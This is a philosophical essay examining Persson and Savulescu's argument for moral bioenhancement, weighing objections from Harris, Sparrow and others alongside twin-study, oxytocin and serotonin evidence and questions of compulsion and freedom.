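Rakić's own solution, in *Integration of cognitive and moral enhancement* (2012), is that cognitive enhancement is permissible only as a means to moral enhancement. Moral enhancement would not have to come first, and both kinds would be voluntary. One of Rakić's examples is adding iodine to salt where diets lack it, since iodine-deficient populations average about 13 IQ points less than others. It would not be permissible for a student to take the stimulant methylphenidate just to outdo classmates.

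A moral purpose, however, does little to prevent the misuse that worries Persson and Savulescu. For Rakić, an act has a moral purpose if it aims at someone's well-being, including one's own, and harms nobody else. A virologist who takes a memory drug to help her find a cure for a disease meets this standard, yet an attacker could use her published results. Rakić accepts that a few psychopaths would be enough to cause ultimate harm and that the probability of this will never fall to zero. His proposal permits the research that Fenton says is necessary, but most of the danger in claim 2 remains.

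*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that anyone who aims to enhance a person cognitively must partly aim at certain moral goods, because a flourishing intellect requires them. This may be true of intellectual flourishing as a whole, but a bomb-maker needs only a better memory or longer concentration, and a drug could supply those without making him any more honest or fair.

Gordon and Ragonese would restrict who receives cognitive enhancement. Like Fenton, they argue that delaying it would also delay moral enhancement, which they call a "spinning wheel of delays". To avoid this, they propose two stages. In the first, only researchers trying to develop moral enhancement would receive new cognitive enhancements, under regulation. In the second, once safe and effective moral enhancement existed, anyone could choose to have it, and those who did could also have cognitive enhancement.

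Persson and Savulescu consider the objection that one of the researchers might want to destroy the world. They answer that such a person is very unlikely to be in a small, selected group, and that psychological screening would make this even less likely. This is convincing because such a rare wish is a serious danger mainly in large populations. They also admit that the enhancements might leak to the public, but judge this risk smaller than the risk of having no moral enhancement.

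The second stage has a more serious problem. Gordon and Ragonese want to keep cognitive enhancement from an immoral minority, but its members can refuse both treatments and still read what enhanced scientists publish. The first stage avoids much of this problem because the extra brainpower goes into moral enhancement instead of science in general. Once virologists and engineers can receive cognitive enhancement in the second stage, the scheme's safety depends on how many people decline moral enhancement and how well governments guard dangerous knowledge.

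In their 2024 article, Persson and Savulescu write that cognitive enhancement is "perhaps" necessary alongside moral enhancement, so that people can predict the consequences of their actions more accurately. This follows from their later emphasis on mistakes and side effects, since a well-meaning scientist who might release a pathogen by accident needs foresight more than altruism. The drawback in claim 5 remains, because better foresight would also help someone planning an attack.

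## Can people be made morally better, and should they be made to?

Parents and schools already try to make children good. Persson and Savulescu want them to try harder, but doubt that this will be enough. In the commentary republished by the Oxford Martin School, Ronald Bailey quotes their claim from the 2008 paper that traditional moral teaching "has not been anything like as effective and quick" as traditional cognitive enhancement.

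Persson and Savulescu (2012), in *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, explain the difference between moral progress and progress in knowledge by how each passes from one generation to the next. Knowledge accumulates, so a student today can learn in a year what mathematicians took centuries to work out. A person who becomes unusually kind over a lifetime can't pass most of that kindness on, so her grandchildren have to start again. Mathematicians can also put their knowledge into a calculator that anyone can use, but nobody can put generosity into a device. So although people have had great moral teachers for about 2,500 years, their conduct has improved far less than their tools.

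Bailey doubts that moral progress has been so slow. The murder rate in England fell from 24 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to 0.6 in recent times, a 40-fold drop. Incomes per head in Western countries, which he uses to represent scientific and technological progress, have risen nearly 60-fold since the year 1000. On these figures, morals have almost kept pace with technology. But better policing and surgery also reduce murders, and income is a poor measure of destructive power, since a hydrogen bomb is far more than sixty times as powerful as a medieval cannon.

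In their 2011 reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu accept that violence has declined. They cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been proportionally as deadly as typical tribal wars. But they answer that weapons are now so powerful that a single outbreak of violence could end all life on Earth. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that falling murder rates make the world safe, but it makes the slowness of moral progress much less important. Even if moral education has been a great success, it has not been successful enough for a world with engineered viruses, because a population of ten million would still have 60 murders a year at the modern English rate.

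### Knowing and doing

Persson and Savulescu also think teaching is insufficient because of weakness of will. Many smokers know that they should stop, and some are so strongly disposed to addiction that they may need medical treatment to do it. Similarly, people can know that they ought to help distant strangers without caring enough to act, in which case more knowledge will not help much.

Harris replies that much immorality does consist of ignorance. His example is racism, which he thinks is unlikely to be a gut reaction like the fear of spiders. Racists usually hold false beliefs about other groups, and education can correct these. He adds that racism has declined dramatically in a hundred years without drugs, and he expects cognitive enhancement, including education, to reduce it further.

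Persson and Savulescu agree that education works against racism. But, as they remarked in 2008, people who have seen through racism can still react to outsiders with hostility. They suspect that tolerance is often a façade, and cite the mass killings in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. In their 2012 chapter, they also use the example of fear of spiders, which therapists cure by exposing patients to larger and larger spiders. Afterwards, the spiders look the same to the patients but no longer frighten them. A drug might conceivably produce the same change faster.

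Harris's own account of the decline of racism also supports Persson and Savulescu to some extent. He lists public disapproval and legislation among the causes, and these can restrain people who still hold racist beliefs. Harris can accept this, since he thinks racist behaviour is the main problem and that people can learn to be ashamed of their prejudices and not act on them, but it means that correcting false beliefs is only part of the remedy.

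Weakness of will explains why rich people give little to the poor much better than it explains why someone would release a plague. A man who plans for years to kill millions does not have a weak will. He may think the killing is right, or he may not care whether it is. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2012 that the enhancement they recommend would mostly help people act on moral beliefs they already hold. For a fanatic, this would make things worse. Greater sympathy for his victims might stop him. So might correcting the false beliefs that led him to want them dead, which is the remedy Harris prefers.

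The philosophers Carter and Gordon develop the objection further in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, arguing that cognitive and moral enhancement are not separate aims. They claim that a flourishing intellect needs certain moral goods, and that anyone who aims to improve people morally must also aim to improve some of their cognitive abilities. The second claim is plausible, since a kind person who cannot tell what others need will often fail to help them. It holds up even on Persson and Savulescu's own definition of altruism, which includes the ability to imagine what it is like to be someone else.

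The 2008 argument depends only on the claim that cognitive ability can grow without morality, which clearly happens. Persson and Savulescu mention psychopaths, who are known as skilful manipulators and may be good at imagining other people's feelings, but have no sympathy with them. This example is also evidence against Pinker's suggestion that better reasoning by itself leads people to respect the interests of more and more others. Persson and Savulescu point out that a traveller reasoning from self-interest could decide to rob and kill an injured stranger he finds in the wilderness.

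### Fairness in twins

Persson and Savulescu cite animal studies as evidence that morality has a biological basis, which medicine might act on to improve people's moral motivation. In an experiment by the primatologist Frans de Waal, capuchin monkeys often refused a piece of cucumber, or threw it away, when a partner received a grape for the same task. Persson and Savulescu also cite the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's view that women generally have more empathy than men, and suggest making men in general more like those men whose empathy resembles women's. They call a difference between the sexes good evidence of a biological cause, but it is weak evidence by itself because most societies also raise girls and boys differently.

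Their most direct evidence that genes affect the sense of justice is a Swedish twin study that Björn Wallace and three colleagues published in 2007. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject offers they find insulting. According to Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes*, 324 pairs of twins played for about $15, and the smallest share they would accept averaged about a third.

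The researchers compared identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genetic variation. Let *A* be the proportion of the differences between people that comes from genes and *C* the proportion from the environment twins share. In the simplest model, the correlation between identical twins is *A* + *C* and the correlation between fraternal twins is *A*/2 + *C*. Subtracting the second from the first and doubling the result gives *A*. If the correlations were 0.4 and 0.2, for example, genes would account for 40 percent of the differences. Using a more elaborate version of this method, Wallace and his colleagues attributed over 40 percent of the variation in rejecting offers to genes. The method assumes that the environments of fraternal twins are as similar as those of identical twins. If people treat identical twins more alike, the estimate is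 too high.

Persson and Savulescu report that identical twins resembled each other in both the offers they made and those they accepted in the ultimatum game. The claim about the offers they made seems to be wrong. Reuter, Felten and colleagues (2013) write in *The influence of dopaminergic gene variants on decision making* that the only twin study of the game up to then had detected no genetic influence on the proposers. So the study linked genes to how people react when others treat them unfairly, but not to how fairly they treat others, which matters more for moral enhancement. De Waal's monkeys similarly protested only when they themselves got the worse deal.

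Later twin studies also had mixed results. Jin, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis*, had 93 pairs of young twins in Beijing respond to 48 offers each. They found moderate heritability both in how the twins judged the offers and in how quickly they adjusted their idea of a fair one. The twins became more willing to accept a given split from human partners as the game went on, so a partly genetic response changed within one session. Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, found relatively small genetic effects on contributions to a common fund, which test cooperation more directly.

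Even high heritability would not show that a drug or a genetic change could make people fairer. Heritability measures how much of the variation in a population comes from genes. In a passage quoted in Natural Rationality's *The Ultimatum Game* (2007), Wallace and his colleagues describe it as "genetically determined variation around some average behavior". Researchers cannot tell from it which genes matter or how to alter their effects safely. Even after researchers identified the gene for Huntington's disease in 1993, doctors still could not stop the disease twenty years later. Conversely, an anaesthetic makes everyone unconscious, regardless of why some people are normally more alert than others. To find out whether a drug improves people's morals, researchers have to test it on people.

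### Oxytocin and serotonin

In 2008 the most promising candidate was oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and bonding. In a 2005 study that Persson and Savulescu describe in their 2012 chapter, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues tested it with a trust game. An investor gives some money to a trustee, who receives three times that amount and decides how much to return. Investors who had inhaled oxytocin from a nasal spray gave significantly more than those who had inhaled a placebo.

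By 2012, studies had also found that oxytocin can increase bias towards one's own group. A team led by Carsten de Dreu asked people whether they would sacrifice one person to save several. Those who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own, while those on a placebo made no significant distinction. In a game between groups, oxytocin increased cooperation within a group but reduced it with outsiders when this protected the group. Persson and Savulescu conclude that oxytocin would have to be combined with reasoning against racial and other prejudice. The bias is a serious drawback for their purpose, because a terrorist cell also depends on trust among its members, and a drug that strengthened loyalty to one's own side could make an attack more likely.

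Researchers have since had trouble repeating even the original result. *Oxytocin and Trust* describes a replication with 677 men in Germany and Belgium that found no effect when investors and trustees met briefly beforehand, as they had in the first experiment. Kroll et al. then tested another 211 people and combined the results with data from 321 participants in the earlier replication. They found no increase in trust, and the combined data indicated that any effect was too small to interest most laboratories.

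Distrustful men may be an exception, as the earlier replication had suggested that they might respond to oxytocin. A study published in August 2026 tested this in 359 men with a low disposition to trust. According to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, those who took oxytocin entrusted about 15 percent more money to a stranger than those who took a placebo. Because the researchers had fixed their hypothesis in advance, this is much better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards. But it conflicts with the finding of Kroll et al. that a person's usual level of trust made no difference, and nobody yet knows whether the effect holds for women.

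Trust is not a virtue in every situation, so the effect on empathy may matter more. Niazi (2026), in *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, reports that oxytocin had an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations in a review of more than 1,100 participants. That would put the average person on oxytocin above about 59 percent of people without it, though Niazi says the effect is smaller after correcting for unpublished results. The same review reports an effect of 0.37 for mindfulness programmes lasting more than 24 hours. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this does not prove that meditation works better, but the best-studied drug for moral enhancement has yet to show any advantage over a traditional method.

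The other candidates in 2008 were selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), common antidepressants that make more of the brain chemical serotonin available. In one study that Persson and Savulescu cite, people who took the SSRI citalopram divided money more fairly with a partner. In another, people cooperated less after researchers lowered their serotonin, and in a third, people with lowered serotonin rejected more unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Jin and colleagues say that several studies consistently link higher serotonin to fewer rejections.

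This is awkward for Persson and Savulescu, because they treat rejections in the twin study as a sign of a sense of justice. If they are right, raising serotonin weakens that sense. They note that SSRIs might make people easier to exploit, but wonder whether people with low serotonin are just more irritable. But if rejections mainly show irritability, the twin study is poor evidence about justice.

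More recently, *Direct serotonin release in humans shapes aversive learning and inhibition* found that raising serotonin made people less sensitive to losses and better at restraining impulses. It also improved their memory for words. These changes might prevent impulsive violence, but they would not prevent a carefully planned murder. Harris had doubted that any treatment could weaken bad emotions without also weakening good ones, such as our horror at torture, and the results for both drugs so far support his doubt.

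None of this refutes Persson and Savulescu, since claim 4 is that sufficient moral enhancement is not possible now or likely soon. In 2011, they wrote that finding and applying the techniques would take "quite possibly too much time". A year later, they called moral bioenhancement worthy of the name "practically impossible at present" and conceded that researchers might never discover it. They attributed the lack of results to the field being only a few years old. After more than a decade of further research, that explanation is weaker and claim 4 looks even better supported.

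### Compulsion

In a passage that Harris quotes, Persson and Savulescu say that if safe and effective moral enhancements are found, there are "strong reasons to believe that their use should be obligatory". They argue that the people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to choose it. A voluntary programme would attract conscientious people who worry about being selfish but miss almost everyone who wants to commit mass murder.

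This is a good argument against relying on volunteers, but it also counts against compulsion. People who would refuse a voluntary treatment would also try to evade a compulsory one, and someone able to build a biological weapon could probably avoid taking a pill. If 99 percent of the population took it, the remaining 1 percent would include a disproportionate number of the people it was meant for.

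Treating children would largely avoid this problem, and in 2012 Persson and Savulescu said that some children should undergo moral bioenhancement, just as children now undergo moral education. Neither requires the child's consent, and character is easier to shape while it is still developing. They also thought the children would be unlikely to regret the treatment later, since they might otherwise have become criminals, but that is true of only a few. If one child in a million would grow up to attempt a catastrophe and nobody could tell which, the programme would have to treat all of them. A side effect that harmed one child in ten thousand would harm about a hundred of that million. Today's adults would also remain as they are, so the protection would take a generation or more to arrive.

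Another question is who would run such a programme. The Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) points out that if people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu think, the people who design the policy will be deficient too. Persson and Savulescu had already raised this "bootstrapping problem", and they consider using moral enhancement wisely a greater difficulty than paying for the research. They answer only that too much pessimism could lead people to give up on moral enhancement too early. That may justify research, but it does not justify giving a government the power to alter everyone's motives, since a ruler could use the same clinics to produce obedience and call it altruism.

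Compulsion is less necessary for climate change, the main subject of the 2012 chapter. A democracy can act once a majority cares enough about future generations, so a treatment that made many willing people slightly more altruistic could help. The same treatment would do little about the rare attackers in claim 3, for whom Persson and Savulescu first proposed compulsion.

### The freedom to fall

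Harris objects to moral bioenhancement even if it works. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that even God could not have made sin impossible while leaving people free. He argues that if someone cannot do wrong, doing right is no longer a choice, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He accepts moral education because it gives people reasons to be good but leaves them able to be bad.

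Persson and Savulescu reply that moral bioenhancement would leave people free whether or not their choices are determined, that is, fixed by earlier causes. If people can be free even though their choices are determined, the treatment would cause them to do what they think good more often, just as their upbringing or natural kindness might, and they would be as free as a naturally good person is now. If people are free only because their choices are not fully determined, no treatment can completely control them, because their freedom limits how well it works.

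The first half of this reply needs an extra condition. Even if determined choices can be free, some causes still take freedom away, as hypnosis or brainwashing might. Whether a treatment does so depends on how it works. Persson and Savulescu accept in 2012 that both biomedical and traditional methods could undermine freedom if misused. They imagine a treatment that leaves people acting for reasons and makes their desire to do right as strong as it already is in the best of us, but not irresistible like a kleptomaniac's urge to steal. Someone who received this treatment would be no less free than someone born kind.

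The second half is less convincing. Even if freedom depends on choices not being determined, a drug might still determine them. A sedative can take away a person's power to choose altogether, so a subtler drug might take away only the power to choose wrongly. And if Persson and Savulescu are right that freedom would limit the treatment, then some treated people could still choose to kill millions. Moral bioenhancement would then preserve freedom but lack the reliability that claim 3 requires.

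Persson and Savulescu also argue that a person can deserve praise without being free to do wrong. They adapt an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a mechanism in someone's brain would force her to decide rightly if she were about to decide wrongly. She decides rightly for her own good reasons, so the mechanism never operates. She could not have decided otherwise, yet she seems to deserve as much praise as anybody else. This is a strong reply to Harris's claim about virtue, but it applies only to a mechanism that never operates. A drug that makes someone more altruistic is among the actual causes of her decision, so defenders of the drug have to rely on the comparison with natural kindness.

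In a later article, Savulescu and Persson imagined a "God machine" that would intervene only when someone chose to act immorally. The philosopher Robert Sparrow replies in *Better living through chemistry* that even this machine could make people unfree, because whoever controlled it would have power over them, just as a slave is unfree even if a kind master never interferes. I think Sparrow's objection is better than Harris's, because it does not depend on whether our choices are determined or whether virtue needs the possibility of vice. It also explains why moral bioenhancement is more worrying when it is compulsory than when it is voluntary.

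Harris writes that he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival. That attitude is admirable in someone risking his own life, but a person who kills everybody also ends everybody's freedom. Police already prevent murders when they can, and few people object that this restricts the would-be murderer's freedom. The objection is much more serious when it concerns the millions of harmless people who would also have to take the treatment.
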